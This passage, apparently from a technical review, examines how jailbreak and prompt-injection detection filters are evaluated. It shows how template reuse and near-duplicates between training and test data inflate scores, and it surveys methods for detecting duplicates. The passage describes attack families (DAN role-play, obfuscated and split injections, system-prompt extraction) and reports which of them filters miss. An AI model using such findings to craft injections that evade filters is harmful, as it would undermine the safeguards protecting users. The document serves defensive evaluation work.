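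Scoring HarmBench's standard behaviours separately from its newer copyright and contextual ones would make the result easier to interpret. A much higher detection rate on the standard behaviours would suggest that AdvBench influenced the result, though the other two kinds may also be inherently harder to detect.

### IBM's test on nine new datasets

Zizzo and colleagues compared fifteen defences, including four small classifiers they had trained on eighteen datasets. They tested all fifteen on nine other datasets, which they call out-of-distribution. They concluded that their three neural classifiers "generalised competitively to new datasets" and beat defences that need far more computing resources to run.

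The table shows the four small classifiers, then four filters trained by other developers. The false-positive rates are calculated from IBM's published precision and detection rates.

| Filter | Detection rate, test portions of the eighteen datasets | Detection rate, nine new datasets | False-positive rate, nine new datasets |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 96.3% | 91.0% | 2.9% |
| BERT | 91.7% | 74.7% | 3.1% |
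| GPT-2 | 85.9% | 75.5% | 1.2% |
| Random forest on single words | 61.8% | 39.6% | 0.02% |
| Granite Guardian 3.0 | 91.6% | 94.4% | 5.2% |
| Llama Guard 2 | 73.3% | 49.7% | 2.2% |
| ProtectAI v2 | 21.7% | 55.1% | 1.5% |
| LangKit injection detection | 40.6% | 65.4% | 1.6% |

DeBERTa's detection rate fell by only five points, and it came close to Granite Guardian, IBM's own guard model, which is many times larger. DeBERTa's AUC fell only slightly, from 0.996 to 0.976, but its false-positive rate rose about sevenfold, from 0.4% to 2.9%. Its precision fell from 98% to 53%, partly because of the extra false positives and partly because attacks made up 16% of the first test and only 3.5% of the second.

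Zizzo and colleagues offer two explanations for why small classifiers perform well. Public data may already cover the variety of jailbreaks well enough, which would make small classifiers a sensible choice. Or defences based on large language models may generalise better, but the public datasets are not varied enough to show it. The origins of the test sets give some support to the second explanation, because several of them resemble the training data more than the label "out-of-distribution" suggests.

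The nine datasets include four with attacks:

- **Jailbreakchat** has 79 prompts that IBM took from the JailbreakChat website in January 2024. IBM's training data included an earlier release of Shen's collection, and the later release lists 79 prompts from the same site.
- **ChatGPT DAN** has 18 prompts in the "Do Anything Now" style, a well-known family of role-play jailbreaks that gave Shen's paper its title.
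- **MaliciousInstruct** has 100 requests that ChatGPT generated. IBM describes them as similar to AdvBench, which was in the training data in three forms, but its creators aimed for a wider range of topics.
- **ToxicChat** supplied 204 prompts from visitors to a public demonstration of Vicuna in March and April 2023.

IBM removed duplicates within and across datasets. These four sets list 401 prompts and the final test had 376 attacks, so the team can have dropped at most 25 of the Jailbreakchat prompts. At least 54 therefore stayed in the test. They may have been missing from the earlier release of Shen's collection or differed slightly from the copies there, or the team may have deleted the training copies and kept the test copies. The two datasets share a source, but the published counts aren't enough to determine how many prompts they shared at the time of training.

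ToxicChat is the best evidence for IBM's claim because it records what people typed into a chatbot, not prompts that a researcher or website collected. DeBERTa missed about 34 of the 376 attacks. Even if all of those were in ToxicChat, DeBERTa caught roughly 80% of the attacks there. Shared sources can't explain the whole result unless many users pasted in jailbreaks they had found online. Some may well have done so, since JailbreakChat was collecting prompts during the weeks ToxicChat covers.

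Two filters that IBM didn't train also caught a larger share of attacks in the new datasets than in the supposedly familiar ones. LangKit's detector, which flags prompts that closely match a stored set of known jailbreaks, went from 40.6% to 65.4%, and ProtectAI's detection rate more than doubled. Part of the rise comes from the change in attack type, because these tools look for jailbreaks and injections, while the training collections also contain many plainly harmful questions. But a detector that relies on resemblance to known jailbreaks would not do so well on attacks unlike anything already in circulation. DeBERTa's 91% is therefore better evidence of how well it detects jailbreaks that were already public in 2023 than of how well it detects new ones.

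## How shared templates and near-duplicates raise test scores

A training set and a test set can have no prompts in common and still contain the same attacks, because researchers often build large datasets from templates. A template is a fixed wording with a gap for a request, so one role-play script and fifty requests make fifty jailbreaks. If some of these are in the training set and the rest are in the test set, a filter that learns to recognise the script will flag them all, and its test score will be high even if it would miss an unfamiliar script.

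### Twenty templates, a thousand attacks

Suppose a developer inserts 50 requests into each of 20 templates to make 1,000 attacks, then randomly assigns 800 to the training set and 200 to the test set. Each template supplies about 40 training examples and 10 test examples. A template would be new to the filter only if all 50 of its examples fell in the test set, and the odds against that are more than 10³⁰ to one. The filter is therefore tested on 200 new texts that use templates it saw in training. If the developer used the same 50 requests in every template, the filter has seen the requests in training too, and only the pairings are new.

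Removing exact duplicates still leaves near-duplicates. *Do You Really Need a GPU to Guard Your LLM?* (Majhi, Gupta et al., 2025) pooled nine public sources, including 7,700 prompts from GPT-Fuzzer, a tool that makes jailbreaks by varying templates. Removing duplicates cut the pool from 56,271 prompts to 43,523. The team then split the pool at random and compared hashes (short codes computed from each text) to confirm that no text was on both sides. But changing a single character changes the hash, so two prompts made from the same template pass this check.

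On that split, the best of their word-frequency classifiers matched a fine-tuned language model. When the team trained on four of the sources and tested on the other five, every word-frequency classifier had an F1 below 0.43. Because attacks made up 97% of that test set, this means each classifier detected less than about 28% of them. Unfamiliar templates are only part of the reason, because the type of attack also changed. The attacks in the training sources are mostly jailbreaks, while the test sources consist largely of plain harmful requests such as AdvBench's.

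A grouped split puts all examples made from the same template or request in either the training set or the test set, never both. *Do Encoders Suffice?* (2026) uses this method to test classifiers that judge the replies of 16 language models. Every model answered every question, so each question appears up to 16 times, and a random split would let a classifier learn which questions tend to draw harmful answers. *DriftNet* (2026) applies the same idea to 12,536 records of AI agents at work. Task templates are the main source of repetition in those records, and without a grouped split, a filter could score well by recognising the task.

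### How familiar items raise the average

When only some of the test items are familiar, the overall score is a weighted average. If *q* is the share of familiar items, then

observed score = *q* × (score on familiar items) + (1 − *q*) × (score on new items)

Suppose 60% of the attacks in a test set are near-duplicates of training examples, differing only by small edits or paraphrase. If a filter catches 99% of the near-duplicates and 60% of the other attacks, its overall detection rate is 0.6 × 0.99 + 0.4 × 0.60 = 0.834, or about 83%. A reader who sees only that figure can't tell that the filter misses 40% of new attacks.

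An evaluator who can identify the familiar items can score familiar and unfamiliar items separately. In the 20-template dataset, every test item comes from a familiar template, so there are no unfamiliar items to score. This means *q* is 1, the second term of the formula is zero, and the score contains no information about new templates.

*Spend Classification Without Leakage* (2026) measures both parts of the formula for a system that sorts purchases into categories. A fine-tuned encoder was right on 54.0% of test rows whose item description had appeared in training and on 29.6% of the others. Its overall accuracy was 43.8%, which implies that about 58% of the test rows had familiar descriptions. When the researchers used a grouped split, which puts all rows for the same item in either the training set or the test set, accuracy was 40.4%.

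That is a fall of 3.4 points, much less than the 24.4-point gap between familiar and new items. One likely reason is that the items without a copy in a random split are mostly rare purchases, which are harder to classify anyway, while the grouped test also includes common purchases. Grouping also leaves in some helpful clues, such as brand names that appear in both the training and test data. Across 24 comparisons of models that learn from the words in the description, the random split overstated accuracy by 0.8 to 8.6 points. So the gap between familiar and new items within one test can greatly exaggerate how far the score will fall when the evaluator corrects the split.

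As a check, the same researchers tested a model that ignores the text and always guesses the most common category. Its accuracy barely changed between the two splits. A large change would have meant that the splits differed in something besides repeated text.

### Why 200 test items can be worth 24

Shared templates also make a score look more precise than it is. A filter tends to get most examples of a template right or most of them wrong, so the tenth example adds little to what the first nine showed. Let *n* be the number of test items, *m* the number made from each template, and *ρ* the correlation between the filter's results on two items from the same template. The test then carries about as much information as this many independent items:

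effective sample size = *n* / (1 + (*m* − 1) × *ρ*)

If a test has 200 items from 20 templates, with 10 items per template and a correlation of 0.8 between results on items from the same template, its effective sample size is 200 / (1 + 9 × 0.8), or about 24. For a filter with 90% accuracy, the usual 95% margin of error is about 4 points either way with 200 independent items, but about 12 points with 24. A second filter that scored 82% on a similar test might be just as good.

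The developer needs more templates, because making more examples from the same 20 hardly helps. If examples from the same template have a correlation of 0.8, the effective sample size can't exceed 20 / 0.8, or 25, even with a million examples.

This problem remains even if the filter has never trained on anything like the test data. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) uses a test set with 175,000 attack examples generated from BIPIA. BIPIA has 250 attack instructions, so each one appears in at least 700 examples on average. If the correlation were also 0.8 here, the 175,000 examples would provide about as much information as 310 independent ones.

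Liu's tests on AgentDojo show how much the choice of templates can matter. One test set has 432 injected tool outputs made from three attack templates, and another has 720 made from five different templates in the same simulated environment. At a 1% false-positive rate, the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 caught 69.4% of the attacks in the first set and 78.8% in the second. This nine-point gap may just reflect which templates happened to be in each set, since there were so few of them, although it would be too large to attribute to chance if all the outputs were independent.

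### Copies made before the split

Developers sometimes create the duplicates themselves by oversampling a rare class, which means copying its examples until the classes are balanced. Suppose a dataset has 100 hateful posts and 900 harmless ones, and the developer copies the hateful posts until there are nine of each. If the developer then splits the data for five-fold cross-validation, the chance that a given hateful test post has no copy in the training data is 0.2⁸, or about three in a million, so the classifier can detect hateful posts by memorizing them.

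Copying also raises F1 even without memorisation, because it changes the class balance of the test data. A classifier with an 80% detection rate and a 5% false-positive rate has an F1 of 0.71 on the original posts and 0.86 on the balanced set. A developer can avoid both problems by splitting the data first and copying only the training examples.

Arango, Pérez and Poblete (2020), whose work Yin and Zubiaga review, re-examined two hate speech classifiers that other researchers considered state of the art on a set of Twitter posts. The developers of one had oversampled before cross-validation. The developers of the other had extracted features from the training and test data together, so the numbers representing each post depended on the test set. Both classifiers lost around 30 F1 points on a different dataset.

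Leakage probably explains only part of that loss, since definitions of hate speech also differ between datasets. Yin and Zubiaga also describe a 2018 study by Gröndahl and colleagues in which two other classifiers lost more than 30 points when tested on a different set of Twitter posts.

Extracting features from the training and test data together inflates test scores mainly when the extraction uses the labels. Word counts from the whole dataset reveal little about which test posts are hateful, but a neural network trained on labelled test posts can encode their labels in the features it produces, and a second classifier can then recover the labels from those features.

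Augmentation, which adds reworded versions of existing examples, carries the same risk as oversampling, but with near-duplicates in place of exact copies. *PIDS-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for injection filters, used GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase every harmless prompt taken from public datasets, in one to three rounds. It also made some of its attacks from templates. It removed exact matches and near-duplicates to reduce leakage, but a paraphrase can differ enough to survive this filtering and still ask the same thing as a training prompt. It is safer to divide the original prompts between training and test before paraphrasing them.

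### Testing on new templates

*The Model's Tell* (Zhang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) most clearly measures how much familiar templates can inflate a score. It studies attacks meant to make a language model reveal hidden text, such as the developer's instructions. The paper's filter, LeakGauge, appends a sentence such as "Based on the above, I will give my system prompt" to the input and records the probability that the language model assigns to each token of that sentence. A small neural network then turns those probabilities into a risk score.

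For comparison, the team built a version that adds no sentence and instead uses the probabilities of the input's last 20 tokens. In an attack, those tokens are mostly the attacker's own words, so this version can learn to recognise particular wordings.

The team had 83 attack templates and 212 sets of hidden instructions. They kept 30% of each out of training, then tested the filters on every combination of familiar and new templates and instructions. The table shows the AUC averaged across eleven language models.

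| Hidden instructions | Attack templates | Last 20 tokens of the input | LeakGauge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar | Familiar | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| New | Familiar | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Familiar | New | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| New | New | 0.75 | 0.97 |

New hidden instructions made almost no difference to either version. New templates lowered the comparison version's score by 0.21 but barely affected LeakGauge. On one model, Llama 4 Scout, the comparison version fell from 0.98 to 0.56, which is close to guessing. A developer who used only a random split would have thought the two versions were about equally good.

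The size of the effect depends on the task. In a second experiment, the hidden text was a set of retrieved documents instead of instructions, and new templates lowered the comparison version's score about half as much as in the first.

In another case, test prompts that opened like training prompts didn't inflate the score on a random split. Mirza Akhi generated the 5,441 prompts in *Prompt Injection Detection using DeBERTa-v3*, most of them by combining 12 task wordings with 48 short documents and adding an instruction. On the random split, 70.1% of the test prompts had the same first 50 characters as a training prompt, but the classifier's accuracy was 100%, so it was right on all the other prompts too. Its accuracy was 75.5% on a harder test set that Akhi made with new documents, new attack wordings and three types of attack that were missing from training.

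The errors suggest that repeated wording did not cause that gap. In the harder test, the classifier caught all 323 attacks of types it had trained on, even though the documents and wordings were new. Every attack it missed was of a type absent from training.

Akhi then tested the effect of templates directly by adding 24 attacks to the training data, from two types it had lacked. Obfuscated attacks encode an instruction in a format such as hexadecimal, and split attacks divide it into pieces. The dataset has 480 attacks of these two types, all built from a few parts. For example, each obfuscated attack combines one of six opening phrases with one of five encodings. The 24 training examples used only some of the parts, so Akhi could test the classifier on about 147 attacks that shared no parts with them, along with 418 harmless prompts.

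The classifier reached 97.6% accuracy on the test whose attacks used new parts, and it caught every one of those attacks. On a similar test whose attacks reused parts from the training examples, its accuracy was 97.2%. Familiar templates therefore gave it no measurable advantage, but the parts were new only in a narrow sense, since they all came from the same generator as the training parts.

A separate set of 200 prompts exposed a problem that neither score had revealed. Akhi used encodings and ways of splitting text that were not in the dataset, and gave half of the prompts harmless instructions. The table compares the classifier with and without the 24 added training examples.

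| | Without them | With them |
|---|---|---|
| Obfuscated attacks caught | 23.3% | 96.0% |
| Harmless obfuscated prompts passed | 92.0% | 9.3% |
| Split attacks caught | 96.0% | 100.0% |
| Harmless split prompts passed | 76.7% | 35.3% |

The added examples made the classifier flag almost any obfuscated or split prompt, harmless or not. Its balanced accuracy fell from 58% to 53% on obfuscated prompts and from 86% to 68% on split ones. Akhi attributes this to the training data, which had no harmless prompts in either form. The template test's 418 harmless prompts didn't include any either, so that test could not detect these false positives. Other filters have this weakness too. ProtectAI v2, for example, let through only 12% of the harmless obfuscated prompts.

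A test can use new templates and still share a misleading pattern with the training data. Holding out templates shows whether a filter depends on particular wordings. The evaluator has to include attacks and harmless prompts of the same form to find out whether the filter can tell them apart.

### Holding out part of BIPIA

BIPIA provides half of its attack instructions for training and half for testing. Liu searched PIGuard's public training data and found 71 of the 125 training instructions but none of the test instructions. PIGuard detected 95.1% of BIPIA attacks from the test half alone and 97.9% of attacks from both halves combined.

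Removing the familiar instructions made little difference. Liu attributes this to both halves coming from the same generator and to the benchmark inserting them into the same kinds of emails, tables and code. PIGuard's training data included 1,116 complete BIPIA inputs, so it covered the format even when the instruction was new.

Liu also found that familiar instructions may give no advantage in an unfamiliar format. PIGuard's training data included 53 of the 62 attack instructions in InjecAgent, but as short prompts. When Liu placed all 62 inside tool outputs from τ-bench, PIGuard caught 52.1% of the outputs with familiar instructions and 55.8% of those with new ones. This evidence is limited because the new group had only nine instructions, repeated across roughly 85 outputs. If results for outputs sharing an instruction had a correlation of 0.8, the 85 would be equivalent to about 11 independent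 outputs. The margin of error would then be nearly 30 points, so a moderate advantage from familiar instructions could easily go undetected.

Zhang and colleagues used BIPIA differently, by holding out types of content. They sorted its examples into five domains, trained a version of LeakGauge on emails and question answering, and tested it on code, tables and abstracts. In this version, the added sentence was about obeying an instruction embedded in a document. The AUC was 0.971 on 21,849 examples from the new domains.

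It is less clear whether the attacks were also new. The team describes separating the domains but not the attack instructions. Unless the team also separated the instructions without reporting it, many of those in the table and abstract examples would have appeared in the training emails too, because BIPIA uses one pool of instructions for all text. The instructions in the code examples would have been new, since they come from a different pool.

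For tables and abstracts, then, the test probably combined new content with familiar attacks. In the experiment on hidden instructions, even the version that relied on wording scored 0.97 on that combination. The BIPIA result is good evidence that the filter can handle new kinds of documents, but much weaker evidence that it can recognise new injections. LeakGauge's strong results on new templates make recognising new injections plausible, but they come from a different task. Reporting the AUC for code separately would help, because code is the only domain where the instructions should be new.

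## Methods for finding duplicates between training and test data

To score familiar and unfamiliar test items separately, an evaluator first has to find which ones have close matches in the training data. With hundreds of thousands of prompts, there are too many to compare by hand, so researchers use software to flag the matches. The methods differ mainly in how much a text can change before they miss the match.

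### Exact matches

The simplest method normalises every text, for example by converting it to lower case and collapsing repeated spaces. It then hashes each text and looks for test hashes that match training hashes. This is fast even for millions of texts and almost never gives a false match. But it misses edited copies and exact copies inside longer prompts, because the hash depends on the whole text.

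Searching for a fragment of each text finds copies inside longer texts. Liu searched PIGuard's training data for the first 80 characters of every BIPIA attack and the first 120 characters of the documents that BIPIA hides attacks in. The search found the attack instructions, as well as 31% of BIPIA's clean emails, 22% of its clean code and 0.3% of its clean tables.

Harmless test text that duplicates training data can raise a filter's detection rate as well as lower its false-positive rate. If a filter has learned to give certain harmless test emails very low scores, the threshold that produces a 1% false-positive rate will be lower, and more attacks will score above it. An audit for duplicates should therefore check harmless text as well as attacks.

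### Shared word sequences

An n-gram is a run of *n* consecutive words. "How do I reset my password" contains four 3-grams, starting with "how do I". Some checks flag a test item if it shares a single n-gram with the training data. Others calculate containment:

containment = (the test item's n-grams that occur in the training data) / (all n-grams in the test item)

Containment finds lightly edited copies, and it finds a short request inside a long training prompt, because all of the request's n-grams are there.

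Many checks use *n* = 13, following OpenAI's GPT-3 paper, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020). OpenAI searched for shared 13-word sequences to remove benchmark text from GPT-3's training data. When it later measured the remaining overlap, it chose *n* for each benchmark based on the length of the shortest examples, up to a maximum of 13. A check that always uses 13 misses duplicates of prompts with fewer than 13 words.

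A prompt with *m* words contains *m* − 12 sequences of 13 words, or none if it has fewer than 13 words. A 13-gram check would therefore miss JailbreakBench's four-word prompt "Write a keylogger script" no matter how many times it appeared in the training set. Replacing one word can also remove every match for a longer prompt. In a 25-word prompt, for example, all 13 sequences include the middle word.

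*Evaluation data contamination in LLMs* (2024) compared *n* values of 8, 10, 13 and 20 on general language models. In almost every case, values above 8 missed examples that had raised the models' scores. Many harmful requests are too short even for a value of 8. *Investigating Data Contamination for Pre-training Language Models* (2024) concludes that the right value depends on the length of the test items. *Latxa* (2024), which presents a Basque language model, set *n* from the quartiles of item length in each benchmark and left shorter items out of the calculation, which is more honest than counting them as clean when the method could not have flagged them.

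Some checks count characters instead of words. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) takes a 50-character piece starting at each word and searches the training text for it. It labels an item "clean" if less than 20% of its pieces appear there, "dirty" if at least 80% do, and "suspicious" in between. The keylogger request has 24 characters, so it is too short for this check as well.

Matching on short sequences flags too many texts as duplicates, because unrelated texts share them. When building a guard model for Russian and English, Oblakov, Sadiekh and Kokuykin (2026, *HiveTraceGuard-Pro*) first tried to remove training examples that shared 4-character sequences with their test sets. This rule deleted 92–96% of the candidates, so they switched to 3-word sequences.

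Even a 13-word match can be a coincidence. *Language model developers should report train-test overlap* (Zhang, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) lists stock phrases that produce matches, including "If you have any questions, please feel free to give me a call." That sentence has 13 words, so any two emails containing it would count as overlapping.

No word-matching method detects translations. Oblakov and colleagues scanned a test set of 4,417 prompt injections, in both Russian and English, for overlap with the training data. At least 27.1% of the Russian set overlapped, but only 0.07% of the English set did, although the two contain the same items. They warn against concluding from the low English figure that those items are independent of the training data.

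### MinHash and locality-sensitive hashing

MinHash finds texts that share many short sequences without comparing every pair. Checking 5,000 test prompts against 500,000 training prompts pair by pair would take 2.5 billion comparisons.

The method estimates Jaccard similarity, which the textbook chapter *Finding Similar Items* uses as its measure of how much two sets overlap. First, the program breaks each text into a set of short overlapping pieces called shingles, such as 3-word sequences. For two sets *A* and *B*, the similarity *s* is the number of shingles in both divided by the number in either:

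*s* = |*A* ∩ *B*| / |*A* ∪ *B*|

The program then does the following:

1. It applies a random hash function to every shingle in a text and keeps the smallest value. Every shingle in the two texts combined is equally likely to have the smallest value, so the two texts get the same result with probability *s*.
2. It repeats this with many hash functions. The resulting list of values is the text's signature.
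3. It cuts each signature into *b* bands of *r* values. Two texts become a candidate pair if all *r* values match in at least one band.

The third step is locality-sensitive hashing. Texts with an identical band go into the same bucket, and the program compares only texts that share a bucket.

The chance that all *r* values in a band match is *s*^r, so the chance that none of the *b* bands match is (1 − *s*^r)^b. The probability of catching a pair is therefore

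1 − (1 − *s*^r)^b

This gives an S-shaped curve, which Leskovec (2025) presents in Stanford lecture slides as the core of the technique. The table shows the curve for two settings.

| Jaccard similarity | 20 bands of 5 values | 450 bands of 20 values |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 4.7% | under 0.01% |
| 0.5 | 47.0% | 0.04% |
| 0.6 | 80.2% | 1.6% |
| 0.7 | 97.5% | 30% |
| 0.8 | 99.96% | 99.5% |

*Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* (2021) uses the larger setting, but with the meanings of *b* and *r* swapped. This setting separates similar from dissimilar pairs more sharply, but needs 9,000 hash values per text. *DataComp-LM* (2024) uses 93 bands of 15 values, which puts the steep part of the curve in nearly the same place with 1,395 hash values per text. A second check can then remove false candidates. In the 2021 paper, two texts count as duplicates only if their edit similarity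 is also above 0.8.

MinHash detects shared templates much better than shared requests. Suppose a 100-word role-play script ends with a 12-word request. Two prompts with the same script and completely different requests share 98 of 122 distinct 3-word shingles, a similarity of 0.80, so the first setting almost always catches them. If the prompts instead have the same request and completely different scripts, they share only 10 of 210 shingles, a similarity of 0.05, and the setting almost always misses them. IBM's training data had this second kind of overlap, since different attack programs had started from the same AdvBench requests.

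Small edits to short prompts can also hide duplicates. Changing the fifth word of a 10-word request leaves five of its eight shingles intact, and the two versions have 11 distinct shingles between them. Their similarity is therefore 5/11, or about 0.45, and the first setting catches only about a third of pairs this similar.

### Nearest neighbours in embedding space

An embedding model turns a text into a vector, giving texts with similar meanings vectors that point in similar directions. The usual measure is cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

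cosine similarity = (*u* · *v*) / (|*u*| |*v*|)

For each test item, the evaluator finds the most similar training item and flags the pair if their similarity exceeds a threshold. This can catch a paraphrase that shares no words with the original, and a multilingual model can also match translations.

Embeddings reflect topic as well as meaning, so a harmful request can have an embedding very close to that of a legitimate question about the same subject. *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* (2023) reports many false positives from embedding search, even with a high threshold. Embedding search can also miss duplicates. A short instruction hidden in a long email may barely affect the vector for the whole text, so two emails with the same hidden instruction can seem unrelated. Comparing the instructions on their own avoids this.

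Similarity values are hard to interpret without a reference point. *StepGuard* (2026), which introduces a guard model for AI agents, provides one by also measuring how similar training examples are to each other. The user instructions in five benchmarks had an average similarity of 0.64 to 0.74 with their nearest training example. Within the two parts of the training data, examples had an average similarity of 0.78 and 0.83 with their nearest neighbor. The test instructions were therefore less similar to the training data, on average, than training examples were to each other. In every comparison, at least 99.7% of the test instructions had a similarity below 0.90 with their nearest training example.

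### Compression distance

Compression programs such as gzip save space by storing repeated strings only once. If two texts share a lot of wording, compressing them together takes little more space than compressing one of them. With *C* for compressed length and *xy* for one text followed by the other, the normalised compression distance is

NCD = [*C*(*xy*) − min(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))] / max(*C*(*x*), *C*(*y*))

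Suppose two texts compress to 100 and 110 bytes separately. If they compress to 130 bytes together, the distance is (130 − 100)/110, or 0.27. If they compress to 195 bytes together, the distance is 0.86.

*Exploring Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs through Intent Concealment and Diversion* (Cui, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used this gzip-based distance to thin out a collection that included AdvBench requests, keeping one text from each group with distances below 0.6. The aim was to remove entries with similar meanings but different wording. Gzip is poorly suited to that because it only detects repeated strings.

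The method also works poorly on short prompts. Gzip adds at least 18 bytes to everything it compresses, so two unrelated requests that would otherwise take 40 bytes each have a distance of about 0.69, close to the 0.6 cut-off, even if they share no strings. The method also has no index like MinHash's buckets, so the program has to compress every pair.

### Separating the template from the request

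To find prompts with the same template, an evaluator can replace the request in each prompt with a placeholder and hash the result. Fifty jailbreaks made from one template then have the same hash. Hashing only the requests finds the same request in different templates.

This is easy when the dataset stores the request separately or when the evaluator has the original list of requests. Otherwise, the evaluator can look for long passages that recur across the dataset. *Deduplicating Training Data Makes Language Models Better* does this with a suffix array, a list of every position in the text, sorted alphabetically by the text that follows it. Repeated passages end up next to each other, so one pass through the list finds them all.

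If the templates are public, searching for a distinctive sentence may be enough, although this won't find reworded templates. Liu searched for the opening line of one of AgentDojo's attack templates, among other markers. Oblakov and colleagues found that 10.0% of the attacks in the S-Eval benchmark overlapped with their training data, which contained the same public jailbreak scripts word for word. The overlapping attacks were all in one category.

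### A language model as judge

A language model can judge whether two prompts make the same request. Judging every pair would take far too much computation, so *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples* uses embeddings to find the *k* training items most similar to each test item and has a language model judge only those pairs. This method was more accurate on rephrased items than either n-grams or embeddings alone.

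An audit that checks only the most similar training item for each test item can miss most of the test items that have duplicates. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched the training data of Olmo 3, an open language model, for items equivalent to programming problems in two benchmarks. On one of them, CodeForces, the most similar training item was a duplicate for only 28.4% of problems, but 75.9% had at least one duplicate among the top 100 matches from each dataset.

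However, checking more candidates gives the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge mistakes 5% of unrelated pairs for duplicates and its errors are independent, a test item with 100 unrelated candidates has a 99% chance of at least one false match. Spiesberger and colleagues compared their judge with 190 pairs they labelled by hand. It recognised at least 96% of the equivalent pairs and wrongly flagged at most 5.5% of the unrelated ones, so they used a stronger model to recheck the pairs it flagged. The judge also missed 30.4% of the CodeForces pairs in which one problem covered only part of the other.

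The researchers then ran standard methods on the duplicates they had found. No single method removed more than 6.5% of them. Their combination of MinHash and 13-gram containment removed 0.09% on CodeForces and none on MBPP, the other benchmark. These figures may not carry over to safety data, because the study counts a training item as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test problem. Two programs can be duplicates in this sense with hardly any text in common, whereas paraphrased harmful requests often share important words.

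| Method | Finds | Often misses | Common false matches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalising and hashing | Copies that differ only in case or spacing | Any other edit | Almost none |
| N-gram containment | Copied passages, including a request inside a longer prompt | Paraphrases, translations and items shorter than *n* words | Stock phrases |
| MinHash | Lightly edited copies and long shared templates | The same request in different templates | Texts with the same boilerplate |
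| Embeddings | Paraphrases, and translations if the model is multilingual | Instructions hidden in long documents | Harmful and harmless texts on one topic |
| Compression distance | Texts with many strings in common | Paraphrases in new words | Very short texts |
| Masking the request | One template with different requests | Reworded templates | Harmless texts in a common format |
| Language model as judge | The same request in different words | Pairs that the first search did not retrieve | Misjudged pairs, which add up over many candidates |

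### Two audits of public safety data

The findings of two audits seem to conflict on how much public attack datasets overlap. Narendra excluded AdvBench and HarmBench from the tests in the ESLD paper because too many of their prompts had paraphrases in other datasets. Fomin found no duplicate attacks between datasets in a benchmark that includes AdvBench and HarmBench.

Narendra began with more than 30 public datasets and kept 14 (ten of attacks and four of harmless text). The audit compared each dataset with all the others of the same class. It measured the share of prompts that had at least one 13-word sequence in common with the other datasets, and the share whose nearest neighbour had a cosine similarity of at least 0.85 according to the embedding model MPNet. To pass, a dataset had to score no more than 5% on both measures.

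AdvBench had little 13-gram overlap, but about 15% of its prompts counted as paraphrase duplicates, as did about 10% of HarmBench's. Narendra excluded both. WildJailbreak's paraphrase rate of about 3.5% was below the limit, but Narendra calls it borderline and excluded it too, without giving its 13-gram figure. Three sources of harmless text failed the 13-gram test because they contained templated instructions.

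The datasets that passed were well below both limits. The highest 13-gram figure was 0.07%, and Dolly had the highest paraphrase figure, 0.87%. The 13-gram result is weak evidence for the attack datasets because several consist mainly of short questions. In AART, a set of generated harmful requests, 4.73% of prompts shared a 7-word sequence with other attack datasets, but none shared a 13-word one. The paraphrase check is more informative, and no prompt in any of the ten attack datasets reached a similarity of 0.85. For the four datasets of indirect injections, the long documents around the instructions may partly explain this.

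In an audit of all 18 datasets, Fomin found that 10.5% of the data was exact duplicates shared between datasets. All the duplicates were harmless texts, such as common instructions and email headers. Harmless prompts make up 53% of the benchmark, so if the 10.5% refers to the whole benchmark, about a fifth of the harmless prompts have a copy in another dataset.

Both audits can be right because Fomin counted only exact copies, while Narendra's second test also counted paraphrases, such as a request that one team reworded from another's list. Fomin also found that AdvBench and HarmBench form a tight cluster in the language model's activations, which fits this explanation.

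The percentages also have different denominators. Fifteen percent of AdvBench's 520 prompts is 78, and 10% of HarmBench's 400 is 40. Together, these 118 prompts would be about 0.1% of Fomin's 105,000, so they would barely affect a benchmark-wide average even if the audit had counted paraphrases. They would still matter to anyone who trained on one dataset and tested on the other. Because the overlap is between two datasets, removing one may be enough to make the other a fair test.

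The duplicates in Fomin's datasets mainly affect false-positive rates. When Fomin leaves one harmless dataset out of training and tests on it, copies of some of its texts remain in the other datasets, so the filter may look slightly better at passing unfamiliar harmless text than it is. Fomin expects that removing the duplicates would, if anything, widen the gap between the results of these tests and those of cross-validation.

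### Choosing a threshold and deciding what to remove

A similarity threshold that works for one embedding model or dataset may not work for another. The safest approach is to sample pairs at different levels of similarity, label them by hand and see where real duplicates become common. In Spiesberger and colleagues' data, almost none of the least similar candidates were duplicates. Above 0.8, 60–85% of pairs were, so a cut-off there would still have flagged many false matches.

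Evaluators can also test the search by planting known duplicates. Oblakov and colleagues put test items back into the training data and confirmed that their scan gave each one a containment of 1.0. When they cut 20% off each item, containment was still at least 0.7.

Removing too much data is a problem, particularly for safety filters. Oblakov and colleagues pair harmful examples with harmless ones on the same subject, such as illegal drugs and pharmacology, so that the filter can't simply flag a topic. A stricter rule for near-duplicates deleted too many of these harmless examples, so for most of the data they removed only exact copies of at least 40 characters and marked near matches for review. This left more overlap. Their scan found matches for 21.3% of the prompts in Aegis-2.0, a public benchmark, even though the removal process had covered it.

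After training, the easiest correction is to delete the matching test items and recalculate the score. Oblakov and colleagues did this for several benchmarks.

| Test set | Measured overlap | Result after removing matches |
|---|---|---|
| Russian prompt injections | at least 27.1% | Detection rate changed by less than 0.1 points, from 99.9% |
| Aegis-2.0 prompts | 21.3% | F1 fell from 0.823 to 0.809 with the strictest rule |
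| S-Eval attacks | 10.0% | Detection rate fell from 80.6% to 78.4% |
| ToxicChat | 3.2% | F1 changed by no more than 0.017 |

These small changes suggest that the filter gained little from memorising individual items. But deleting familiar test items doesn't undo what the filter learned from them, which may help it with the rest of the set. Spiesberger and colleagues measured this effect by training Olmo 3 on duplicates of half the problems in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both halves but did not improve on a related benchmark. Deleting the duplicated half and rescoring would therefore not have revealed the effect. Safety filters perform a different task, so their gain could be much smaller, but Oblakov and colleagues decline to treat the 99.9% as an independent estimate.

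The same study gives a reason not to remove everything that looks similar. Training on the non-duplicate texts closest to MuSR's problems barely changed the score, so deleting them would have shrunk the training set for no benefit.

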